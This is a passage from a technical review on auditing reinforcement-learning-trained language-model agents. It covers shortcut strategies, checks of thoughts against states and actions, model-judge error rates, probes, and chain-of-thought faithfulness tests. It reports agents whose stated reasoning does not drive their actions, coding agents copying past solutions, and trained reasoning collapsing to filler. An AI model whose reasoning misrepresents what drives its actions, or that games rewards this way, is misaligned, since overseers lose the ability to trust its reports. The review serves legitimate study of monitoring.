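Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CHART*, found a different kind of dependence in a larger search agent, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained it under a single system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each question. The reward depended on correct answers and format, but the agent also learned to send several searches at once, which saves time and often finds more. They then changed the prompt but kept the task the same:

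| System prompt | Turns with several searches |
|---|---|
| Training prompt | 91% |
| Prompts that ask for or suggest several searches | 45% |
| Prompts that don't mention them | 2% |

The drop occurred because the agent had tied sending several searches at once to the wording of one prompt, not because it lacked the ability. Some of what it learned did carry over to other wordings. On 12 new prompts, it answered 40.6% of questions correctly, compared with 35.8% for the untrained model.

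Training on more varied prompts did not fix this by itself. An agent trained on 33 prompts from the start never sent several searches at once on the new prompts. The best-performing agent trained on three prompts at a time, and each was replaced once the agent had learned the behaviour on it. This agent sent several searches at once on 89% of turns and answered 51.3% of the questions correctly.

### Shortcut or missing ability?

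An agent may fail a changed task because it can't do the task at all. Large Sokoban is a good example, because RAGEN's agent solved only about 21% of even the small puzzles. If each of the two boxes were as hard as one small puzzle, it would solve about 0.21 × 0.21, or 4.4%, of the large ones. The larger grid makes them harder, so we might expect a score near 2.5% from an agent with a general but weak strategy. RAGEN also normally stopped an attempt after ten moves. If that limit applied here, some of the large puzzles may have been impossible to solve.

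One way to separate the two explanations is to give the changed task to models that never trained on the original. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in WebShop and other environments but kept the descriptions of what each action does. AgentLM-14b, which was trained on solved examples rather than by reinforcement learning, fell from 61.2 points in WebShop to 4.4 when the new names were synonyms and 3.1 when they were meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored slightly higher with the new names.

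Synonyms are a better test for a shallow strategy than symbols, because symbols may make the task harder even for some models that haven't learned a shortcut. GPT-5-mini's score fell by only 2 points with synonyms, but dropped from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to look up places and do calculations with tools, one from examples and the other by GRPO. The GRPO agent coped better with renamed tools and changed calculations, such as a tool multiplying by 0.1 instead of 0.5. But both agents did far worse when the tools had to run in the opposite order, often acting as if the old order still applied even though the documentation gave the new one.

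The untrained model lost 8.5 points when the order changed, while versions trained on examples lost between 28 and 40. This suggests that training made the model depend on the original order, although a weaker model also has fewer points to lose.

Another approach is to supply what the agent seems to lack. When Schmied and colleagues made their models try every button once at the start, the 27B model chose almost as well as UCB, so it could use the information that it had failed to collect on its own. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found that coding agents often copied solutions from a project's history or recalled them from training. Telling the agents to write their own solutions sharply reduced this and barely affected their ability to solve problems.

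An agent may not use information it has. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world with a key and a locked door. In three cases it reports, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. An observer who saw only the move would have concluded that the agent couldn't read the grid.

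## Comparing thoughts with the environment and with the actions

A changed task can expose a shallow strategy, but it doesn't show where the agent's reasoning went wrong. The agent may misstate the facts, draw the wrong conclusion from them, or issue a command that doesn't carry out its conclusion. Three comparisons separate these errors:

| Question | What to log | What to extract from the thought | Reference |
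|---|---|---|---|
| Are the claims true? | The environment's full state before and after each action | Claims about where things are and what the action will do | The logged state |
| Does the conclusion follow? | The complete thought | The stated facts, the stated rule and the decision | The decision that the rule gives for those facts |
| Does the action carry out the conclusion? | The command as the agent wrote it and as the environment executed it | The decision | The executed command |

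The log should keep both the command the agent wrote and the command the software ran, because some software replaces an unreadable command with a default one. The result can differ from both commands. In RAGEN's slippery version of FrozenLake, the agent often slides in a direction it didn't choose, so an auditor who compared thoughts with movements would find mismatches in about two thirds of the turns in which the agent made no mistake.

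Extraction is harder than logging because many thoughts are vague. "I'll keep going" contains no claim to check and fits almost any command. Even a detailed thought may not specify the action. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) sampled 16 continuations from a fixed thought and found that the thought did not determine the exact tool call. Each comparison therefore needs an "unclear" label as well as "match" and "mismatch".

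*CORA* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, labels each thought as either consistent or inconsistent. A thought is inconsistent if it contradicts the answer or offers no real evidence for it. This gives a single convenient rate, but the rate combines two problems with different causes.

Auditors also need to report how many claims in the agent's thoughts they could check. Suppose an agent makes 60 checkable claims in 100 turns early in training, and 15 of them (25%) are false. Later it makes only ten in 100 turns, and one is false. The error rate has fallen to 10%, but mainly because the agent describes the game less. This could plausibly happen, since thoughts often get shorter during training.

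### Are the claims true?

In a small game, a program can check most claims once someone has decided what they mean. For example, if the box is two rows up and one column to the left, "the box is on my left" could reasonably be counted as true or false, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the results. The program can check a prediction such as "pushing up will put the box on the target" against the next state.

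Some claims will be true by chance. If the box is on the left in half of all positions, an agent that always writes "left" will be right half the time. A simple control is to check each thought against both its own position and a randomly chosen one. If 60% of claims are true in their own positions and 55% in random ones, the agent's descriptions barely depend on the grid. Running the same check on the model before reinforcement learning shows whether training made false claims more common, a question the RAGEN experiments left open.

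Outside games, a thought may be compared with a test result or an error message. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labelled by hand 120 trajectories, comprising 2,822 steps, from three agents that fix software bugs. One label covers thoughts in which the agent misreads the previous result, for example by saying that a bug is fixed after an error message. They found such misreadings in 3.4% of cases for RepairAgent, 3.3% for OpenHands and none for AutoCodeRover.

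Bouzenia and Pradel write that misreadings were more common in failed attempts. In their figures, this is true of OpenHands (3.3% in failures and 2.8% in successes), but RepairAgent had more misreadings in successes (4.0%) than in failures (3.3%). Ignoring a result was more clearly linked to failure. In failed attempts, RepairAgent's next action did not reflect the previous result in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% in successful attempts.

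This check is needed even when reward is rising. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, the agents became only a little better at keeping track of the facts as their rewards rose.

An auditor can also change the environment and see whether the agent notices. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that operate a phone from screenshots. The researchers covered part of the screen, tampered with its content or changed the goal, so that the original next step no longer made sense. The agent then had to go back or stop.

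The untrained model, Qwen3-VL-8B, handled 13.9% of these altered steps correctly. After training on ordinary screens alone, it handled only 16.8% of them, but 67.1% of ordinary steps. When the training also included altered screens, it handled 80.2% of altered steps and 65.6% of ordinary ones. A test on ordinary screens would therefore have favoured the agent that failed on most altered steps. Most of the improvement came from supervised examples, which alone raised the score on altered screens to 71.2%, and reinforcement learning added the rest.

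This test scores actions, so it can't identify a false thought by itself. It is most useful together with the text of the thoughts. For example, an agent that describes a button now hidden behind a pop-up is probably writing from memory.

### Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

Poker is convenient for comparing thoughts with actions because a simple rule can turn two numbers into a decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026, not the Wang of the dark-room experiments) had language models play Texas Hold'em against each other. Wang gave general models instructions in a prompt and did not train them on poker, so the results show how to measure mismatches, but not how reinforcement learning on a task affects them.

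The first number is equity, roughly the chance of winning the hand. The second is the pot odds, the amount a player must add to stay in divided by the size of the pot after adding it. If a player must add 10 chips to a pot of 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. Adding the chips is worthwhile on average if the equity is higher than the pot odds.

In the main diagnostic run, the model had to write four labelled lines giving its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in without increasing the bet.

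In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The threshold for raising was 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, so under the rule it should have raised. The model copied out the rule correctly but called, explaining that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents".

Calling may be sensible poker, since the rule is crude, but it is still a mismatch because it contradicts the rule the model wrote one line earlier. However, the prompt dictated that rule word for word, so the model may have been overriding a rule it was told to write rather than failing to apply its own. An auditor testing an agent's own reasoning should prefer rules the agent wrote unprompted.

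Haiku produced 1,928 complete responses in this run, and 731 of its decisions differed from a reference action. The reference used the same kind of rule, but with equity calculated from 500 simulated deals. Wang could sort 653 of the errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Estimated equity wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% |
| Reasonable inputs and correct rule, but the wrong decision | 33.4% |
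| Too close to a threshold to classify | 28.8% |

The first row belongs to the first comparison because the model got a fact about the game wrong. Only the second row, which covers 218 decisions, shows conclusions that do not follow from their premises.

All but one of those 218 decisions were too cautious. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare numbers would err about equally in both directions, but that would be true only if the rule recommended folding and raising about equally often. When the rule recommends a raise, the most aggressive option, every possible mistake is on the cautious side. When staying in costs nothing, the pot odds are zero and the rule recommends a raise with any equity above 0.05. The rule therefore accounts for some of the imbalance.

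Two other results are better evidence of a cautious habit. In these errors, the model's stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, so they were not slips over close numbers. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and not comment on the quality of its hand, wrong applications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The ordinary prompt had produced 11.3% wrong applications in the earlier run, so the drop is much larger than the difference between the two runs.

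The mix of errors also depends on the model. Only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors came from applying the rule wrongly, while about half came from bad equity estimates. A better source of facts would therefore help it more than an instruction to follow the rule.

### Does the action carry out the conclusion?

The third comparison looks like the easiest, but Wang's results show how badly a careless method can distort it. One method searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the conclusion. The other read the decision from an explicit tag:

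| Model | Mismatch, free text | Responses parsed | Mismatch, tag | Responses parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Nearly all the mismatches in free text were parser errors, because players discuss several options before they choose one. For example, if a model writes "I should raise. Against a tighter opponent it would be best to call", and then raises, the parser records the conclusion as "call" and wrongly reports a contradiction.

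The model writes the tag just before the command, so it can score almost perfectly by copying one word. A low mismatch rate shows that the command matches the tag, but not that either follows from the paragraph before the tag. An auditor who adds a tag therefore needs the second comparison even more. Adding the tag also changes the prompt, which may change the behaviour of an agent trained on a different format.

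Even a low mismatch rate matters in a long task. Bouzenia and Pradel found that the action did not fit the thought in 1.4% of RepairAgent's steps, 3.2% of OpenHands's and 3.7% of AutoCodeRover's. RepairAgent averaged 34 steps per attempt, so at a rate of 1.4%, about 38% of its attempts would contain at least one mismatch. They found mismatches in 13 of its 40 attempts (33%).

A single mismatch between thought and action can add many steps to a repair attempt. While working on one bug, RepairAgent had a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty change instead. The resulting confusion extended the attempt from step 6 to step 38.

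All three agents had higher mismatch rates in failed attempts than in successful ones: 1.4% and 0.8% for RepairAgent, 3.5% and 1.0% for OpenHands, and 4.8% and 0% for AutoCodeRover. Bouzenia and Pradel also report that 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failures contained a mismatch, compared with one of its ten successes. But the failures were longer, averaging 40 steps compared with 22 for the successes, so they had more chances to contain one. Even at a constant rate of 1.4% per step, we would expect a mismatch in about 43% of the failures and 27% of the successes. The rates per step are a fairer comparison, but with only about ten successes per agent, they don't establish that mismatches cause failure.

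### Right thought, wrong action

Studies of phone agents compare both the thought and the action with a known correct action. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used another model to work out which action each thought implied. An execution gap occurs when the thought implies the correct action but the agent does something else. A reasoning gap occurs when the agent takes the correct action but the thought implies a different one.

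They tested six agents on three sets of phone tasks. These three results, as percentages of all steps, show how much the pattern varied:

| Agent and task set | Both right | Execution gap | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI | 58.1 | 21.8 | 2.9 | 17.3 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B on AITZ | 66.9 | 3.5 | 9.4 | 20.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B on AndroidControl | 70.7 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 18.4 |

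GUI-Owl and AgentCPM-GUI were both trained partly with reinforcement learning. The execution gap was larger than the reasoning gap in 14 of the 18 combinations of agent and task set. Dong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a correct thought into a precise action, such as tapping the right point on the screen. They attribute the larger reasoning gaps to shortcuts from training on solved examples, in which the agent learns to produce the action regardless of its thought. They did not compare the same agent before and after reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether it widens either gap.

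The last row of the table shows why both gaps need reporting. In 10.9% of UI-TARS's steps, either the thought or the action was right and the other was wrong. These mismatches were split about equally between the two directions, so overall accuracy was almost the same for thoughts (76.2%) and actions (76.1%). In one of its main comparisons, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) reports only the difference between the two kinds of mismatch. On tasks that always required a tool, this difference fell from 42.6 points in one large Qwen model to 2.0 in a version that reasons first. In the second model, knowing without acting was only slightly more common than the reverse, but both could still be common.

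The "both wrong" column also includes mismatches, since a thought may imply tapping one wrong button while the agent taps another. To find these cases, an auditor has to compare the implied action directly with the executed one.

Strict matching can also indicate a reasoning gap where none exists. In Dong and colleagues' example of such a gap, the agent wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner of a news app, then pressed the phone's own back key. The two actions probably lead to the same page, but they count as different types. An auditor should list such equivalent actions in advance.

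### How reliable are model judges?

Reading thousands of thoughts by hand is slow, so most researchers use a language model as the judge. Dong and colleagues checked theirs against human labels. Two people labelled 1,800 steps, and the researchers discarded every step that either person found undecidable or that the two labelled differently. On the remaining 1,431 steps, the judge agreed with the human labels 77% to 94% of the time, depending on the agent and the task set. It presumably does worse on unclear steps like the fifth that were discarded.

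These error rates are large compared with the gaps. On AgentCPM-GUI's thoughts in AITZ, the judge was wrong in about 23% of the clear cases, and the two measured gaps added up to 13% of steps, so judge errors could account for both gaps entirely.

The judge may also supply reasoning that the thought lacks. It is given the screen as well as the thought so that it can interpret phrases like "the button below". The judge is AgentCPM-GUI itself, which chooses the correct action in 91% of CAGUI steps on its own. Given a vague thought from GUI-Owl, it may pick the right action from the screen, and the thought would then be counted as correct. This would inflate GUI-Owl's execution gap of 21.8%. Giving the judge the same screen with no thought, or with a thought from a different step, would test for this. If it still finds the correct action, its verdict is weak evidence about the original thought.

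Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, used three judges to check whether an agent's thoughts matched its actions. Each judge read a thought and chose an action 32 times, and the judge's most frequent choice became its vote. A step counted as consistent if a majority of the judges voted for the action the agent had executed.

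This method was tested on 648 steps that people had labeled, half as mismatched and half as consistent. It caught 309 of the 324 mismatches (95.4%) but also flagged 51 of the 324 consistent steps (15.7%). Its overall accuracy on this balanced set was 90%. When most steps are consistent, however, false alarms can make up a large share of the steps it flags.

Qu and colleagues then applied the method to 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B and flagged 24.9% of them. We can estimate the true mismatch rate $m$ from the flagged share $f$, the share of real mismatches that the judges catch, $s$, and their false-alarm rate, $a$:

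$$m = \frac{f-a}{s-a} = \frac{0.249-0.157}{0.954-0.157} \approx 0.115$$

The true rate is therefore closer to 12% than to 25%, and more than half of the flags are probably false alarms. This estimate is rough. Given the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%, and the calculation assumes that the judges err as often on ordinary steps as on the test set.

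The same judges would be almost useless for measuring rates as low as those in the poker study. If 1% of steps were real mismatches, the judges would flag about 16.5% of all steps, and 94% of the flags would be wrong.

In Qu and colleagues' data, the agent's action was correct in 73.7% of the steps that the judges called consistent and only 18.3% of the others, so a mismatch seems to be a useful warning sign. But the judges are also phone agents and may tend towards the correct action whatever the thought implies. They would then flag wrong actions as mismatches more often, which would produce some of this difference even if the thoughts had nothing to do with it.

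People also sorted 108 of the flagged steps by type. In 61%, the agent had used the wrong kind of action, such as typing instead of tapping, which suggests a fault in choosing the action. In 37%, it had used the right kind of action on the wrong target, which suggests a fault in locating things on the screen.

A fixed rule can avoid some of these problems. Hu and colleagues used one to compare the intent in a thought with the action, and gave vague thoughts a neutral score. A rule always scores the same step the same way, but it can be consistently wrong, as the poker parser was. Whichever method auditors choose, they should test it on a few hundred hand-labelled steps from their own agent, keep the unclear steps in the sample, and report both kinds of error.

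### The belief-action gap

The three comparisons cover only what the agent writes. Okcu and colleagues tried to estimate what information the model had available, including any that its thoughts left out, and whether its actions used it well. They studied gpt-oss-20b, without further training, over 3,194 decisions in their key-and-door grid world.

The researchers estimated the model's belief about its situation with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact, such as the agent's position, from the model's internal activations. They inferred how much the agent valued each situation from the moves it tended to make. Together, the two estimates give a regret, which is the value the agent lost by not making the best move in each situation it might have been in.

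The regret has two parts. Let $q$ be the estimated belief, $a$ the chosen action, and $g(s,a)$ the inferred value of the situation that $a$ leads to from $s$:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(s,a)]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[\max_{a'} g(s,a')\big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(s,a')]$$

$R$ is the belief-action gap, the part of the regret due to inconsistency. It is how much worse the chosen action is than the best single action given the belief. $I$ is the part due to uncertainty, or how much more the agent could gain if it knew its exact situation before acting.

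Suppose the probe gives a 60% chance that the agent is just left of the key and a 40% chance that the agent is just below it. Reaching the key is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. Moving right is worth 0.6 on average, and moving up is worth 0.4. If the agent moves up, $R$ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An agent that knew its position would always get 1, so $I$ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the total regret is 0.6.

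Okcu and colleagues compared actions that the model had to choose immediately with actions it chose after reasoning:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency, $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty, $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

They conclude that reasoning made the actions more consistent with the model's beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. That is plausible, but a vaguer belief can reduce $R$ by itself. In the example, if the probe gave each position a 50% chance, moving up would be as good as moving right, and $R$ would fall from 0.2 to 0 even though the agent had made the same move.

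The beliefs did become vaguer after reasoning, or at least harder to read. The probe identified the exact position in 34.8% of new situations before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The inferred values also predicted the agent's actions poorly, with 29.2% correct before reasoning and 45.2% after it, when there were four actions to choose from. Some of the apparent inconsistency before reasoning may therefore come from a poor model of what the agent valued. The drop in total regret depends less on how the regret is split, but in situations that the probes had not seen in training, total regret fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

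### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that a fact can be recovered from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it to choose an action. A failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because the information may be stored elsewhere or in a form the probe can't read. In 15 positions, for example, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered every question about which neighbouring squares were walls, while probes on its activations before reasoning were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

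Asking the model directly is simpler and needs no access to its activations. Okcu and colleagues wrote 38 questions about the grid and the effects of each move. But one answer per question is not enough. In a set of positions linked to failures, the model's single answers about whether the key was next to it were right 67.4% of the time, while its most common answer out of ten was right 97.0%.

The three cases in which the agent walked into a wall it had correctly reported came from these questions. They show that this can happen, but not how often. The separate questions may also have prompted the model to work out something it had not considered when it chose its move.

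A stronger test is to change the information and see whether the action changes accordingly. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the model was from certain activations, and they edited those activations to steer it towards a particular move. The edit produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random edit of the same size.

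## Testing whether the thoughts determine the action

A true thought that matches the action may not have affected it, because the agent's input also contains the observation. In Sokoban, the grid alone may make "Right" the most probable command. The model wrote the thought from the same grid, so the thought and the command would agree anyway.

To test whether a thought influences the action, researchers change the thought but not the observation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic tests, which cut a model's reasoning short, add mistakes to it, reword it or replace it with dots.

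### Cutting the thought short

Lanham and colleagues used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each piece of reasoning after every sentence and made the model answer at once. If it already gives its final answer at that point, the remaining sentences made no difference. Their truncation score is 0 if every shortened version leads to the final answer and approaches 1 if hardly any do. These are four of the eight sets, with the scores from their mistake test in the last column:

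| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems and fewer than 10% of the easy science questions. It had a fairly large influence on the logic questions but raised accuracy by only one point, and it made text completion worse. A high score therefore means that the text affects the answer, but the text may be false or fail to improve the answer.

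Okcu and colleagues ran a finer version of this test on gpt-oss-20b, the agent in the key-and-door grid world. They stopped its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, usually 20 tokens apart, and made it choose one of the four moves at each one. They defined the commitment point as the earliest measured point after which the preferred move never changes.

Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the agent's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning stated a clear conclusion, the agent's preference had typically settled 523 tokens before that statement.

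Early settling doesn't prove that the second half of the reasoning has no effect on the action. The commitment point is visible only in hindsight. If the agent had noted a wall in its way later in the reasoning, it might have changed its move, and sometimes it did change late. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance of at least one more switch. Early settling also isn't evidence against the influence of the text before the commitment point, during which the preferred move changed six times on average.

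Some decisions also settle early because the agent favours one move from the start. Before any reasoning, the move it eventually chose had an average probability of 0.66 when that move was Right, but 0.14 when it was Up or Down. Decisions for Right settled 39% of the way through the reasoning, and decisions for Down settled 61% of the way through. Whether the commitment point is early or late may therefore depend partly on which move the agent chooses rather than on whether its thoughts are useful.

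### Corrupting the thought

In one of Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly reasoned that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. It calculated 6% and chose the option 4.67%, although the question still gave the right figure. (They write that the model tends to pick the closest option, as here, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.)

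The mistake scores are higher than the truncation scores for all eight sets. Some of this difference could be chance, because the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake, and a new continuation can end in a different answer even without a mistake. A fair control would keep the original sentence and resample the rest. Another error lowers the mistake scores, because a different language model wrote the mistakes and only about 80% of them were plausible.

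An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) gave a GPT-4o agent single questions and replaced its first reasoning step with a contradictory one. The final answer stayed essentially the same for 96% of the science questions, 92% of the general knowledge questions and 20% of the mathematics questions. In one case, the replacement step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave its usual answer.

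Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning mostly does not determine what the agent does. But the same audit, which covered only 30 pieces of reasoning, found that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it, so in those cases it had not ignored the false sentence. Auditors should therefore read the reasoning that follows before they count an unchanged answer as evidence that a thought had no effect.

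The test is more informative if each edit has a predictable effect. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses only edits that imply a known new decision. In Sokoban, an auditor could change "the box is on my left, so I should push left" to "the box is on my right". If the agent then moves right, it followed the thought. If it still moves left, it either ignored the thought or relied on the grid. If it moves up, the edit may only have disrupted its choice of action.

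But an agent that can see the grid should reject a false claim about it, so a good agent could look as if its thoughts had no effect on its actions. Corrupting a thought is a better test when the thought contains something the agent can't observe directly, such as a running count or the result of a calculation.

Counting changed actions also misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) instead measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls after an edit. If an edit lowers a move's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent will usually still make that move, but its log-probability falls by 0.41.

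### Replacing the thought

Okcu and colleagues also gave the agent the grid from one decision (A) and part of its reasoning from another (B), where it had made a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the agent gave B's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of B's reasoning they included, and A's move only 0.13 to 0.17. This effect is much larger than the one they got by editing the agent's activations.

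The result for the shortest transplants is suspiciously strong, though. They contained only the first 10% of B's reasoning, and at that stage of an ordinary decision the eventual move has a probability of about 0.35. The agent's preference for Right may explain some of the result. If many of the transplanted thoughts came from decisions that ended in Right, the agent would have favoured that move anyway. Swapping the reasoning of each pair in both directions would cancel the effect of this preference.

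A different experiment avoids the problem. The researchers stopped the reasoning and added a sentence recommending the agent's second choice, which began "Wait, I should double-check this". They report the results for 201 cases in which the second choice was not the move the agent eventually made:

| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Agent switched to its second choice |
|---|---|
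| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the content of the sentence mattered. A single sentence naming a move could usually overturn even a strong preference, so the agent's early settling on a move seems less final. But that sentence came just before the agent had to choose, and the agent may have copied the move from it. The experiment shows that text can determine the action, but not that the agent's own analysis of the grid normally does.

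Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested an agent on a task it couldn't solve from its latest observation alone. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. It occasionally received a message that a file's lock had been switched. The message didn't include the lock's new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history. The experiments used two general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can answer with or without reasoning.

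With reasoning switched off, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% with reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi then took 400 saved situations for each model and replaced the reasoning with other text. A row of dots of the same length did not reproduce the benefit of reasoning, so the benefit did not come only from having more tokens before the answer. Reasoning from another episode and an accurate table of every file's lock status and location also failed to reproduce it.

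It is surprising that the accurate table failed, because it contained everything the agent needed to know. Perhaps the agent has to reason in writing from the state to a decision, and a table omits that reasoning.

The cleanest swap used reasoning written for a history that differed from the agent's own only in the value of one lock. The agent acted on that reasoning even when its own history contradicted it. Because only one value differed, this is better evidence that the thoughts determine the action than a transplant between unrelated grids. It also shows how much damage a hallucinated thought can do when the agent depends on its thoughts.

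### Causal importance and sufficiency

These experiments used models as they were, without training them on the task. To follow the effect of training, it helps to have a single number for each thought. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, proposed two. (This is not the Yu of DAPO.)

Causal importance is based on truncation. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives to its final answer after only the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all of them. The measure averages the difference between the two over every possible cut:

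$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_k \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_T \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the average of $p_k$ and $p_T$, and $D(p\,\|\,m) = p\ln\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-m}$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

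Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.2 after a cut and 0.9 with the full text. Then $m$ is 0.55, $D(0.2\,\|\,0.55)$ is about 0.26 and $D(0.9\,\|\,0.55)$ is about 0.29. Their average is about 0.28 nats.

That is the value for one cut, and the average depends on where the decisive step comes. If the probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 halfway through the text, causal importance is about 0.14, but if the same jump comes after the first tenth, it is only about 0.03. A short, useful calculation followed by a long recheck will therefore appear to have almost no effect. An auditor should look at the whole curve of $p_k$ as well as the average.

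Sufficiency measures whether an outside reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues first delete the answer from the reasoning $t$, which gives $t'$. A second model, the verifier, then follows the reasoning to an answer $\hat{y}$, once with the question $q$ and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\, \hat{y}(q,t') = \hat{y}(t') \,\big]$$

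The thought "24% of 30%, so multiply 0.24 by 0.3" would pass because the verifier can finish the calculation without seeing the question, while "Multiply the two shares" would fail because it leaves out the numbers. The test is lenient, since a strong verifier can fill in missing steps, and a thought that only repeats the question might also pass. As written, the formula also counts a match when the verifier finds no answer either time, so those cases need a separate label.

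A thought can be sufficient but not important. For example, an agent might write out a complete solution after it has in effect chosen its answer. A thought can also be important but not sufficient, because the answer might depend on a few vague words that mean nothing to an outside reader.

### Forty puzzles, trained with and without reasoning

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time, using an outcome reward. The puzzles ranged from arithmetic and geometry to matrix rotation and small sudokus. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, while sufficiency fell on 17.

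These counts show that outcome rewards don't reliably make reasoning matter, as the paper's title says. They don't show that outcome rewards generally stop it from mattering, since 19 out of 40 is only about half. Causal importance and sufficiency both tended to end high where they had started high (the rank correlations were 0.40 and 0.62). This fits Hanna and Corrado's argument that reward can only select thoughts that already help the model.

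Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On matrix puzzles, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. The most extreme example was Llama 3.2-3B, another model tested. After it was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the example format in its prompt.

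A score for causal importance can also be low because the model is unsure of the exact answer even after reasoning. This may happen in puzzles with long answers, such as a whole grid of numbers. If reasoning raises the probability of the answer from 0.01 to 0.05, the answer becomes five times as likely, but the divergence is less than 0.01.

In the best check on these scores, Yu and colleagues repeated each training run with a prompt that made the model answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly, while on the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. The two measures had therefore identified the tasks where training the model to reason improved accuracy, which is stronger evidence than either measure provides alone.

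Results were better in other settings. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% during training, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Qwen2.5-7B ended with high sufficiency on more of the puzzles than the 3B model, while the 1.5B model ended with low scores on most of them.

### From puzzles to agents

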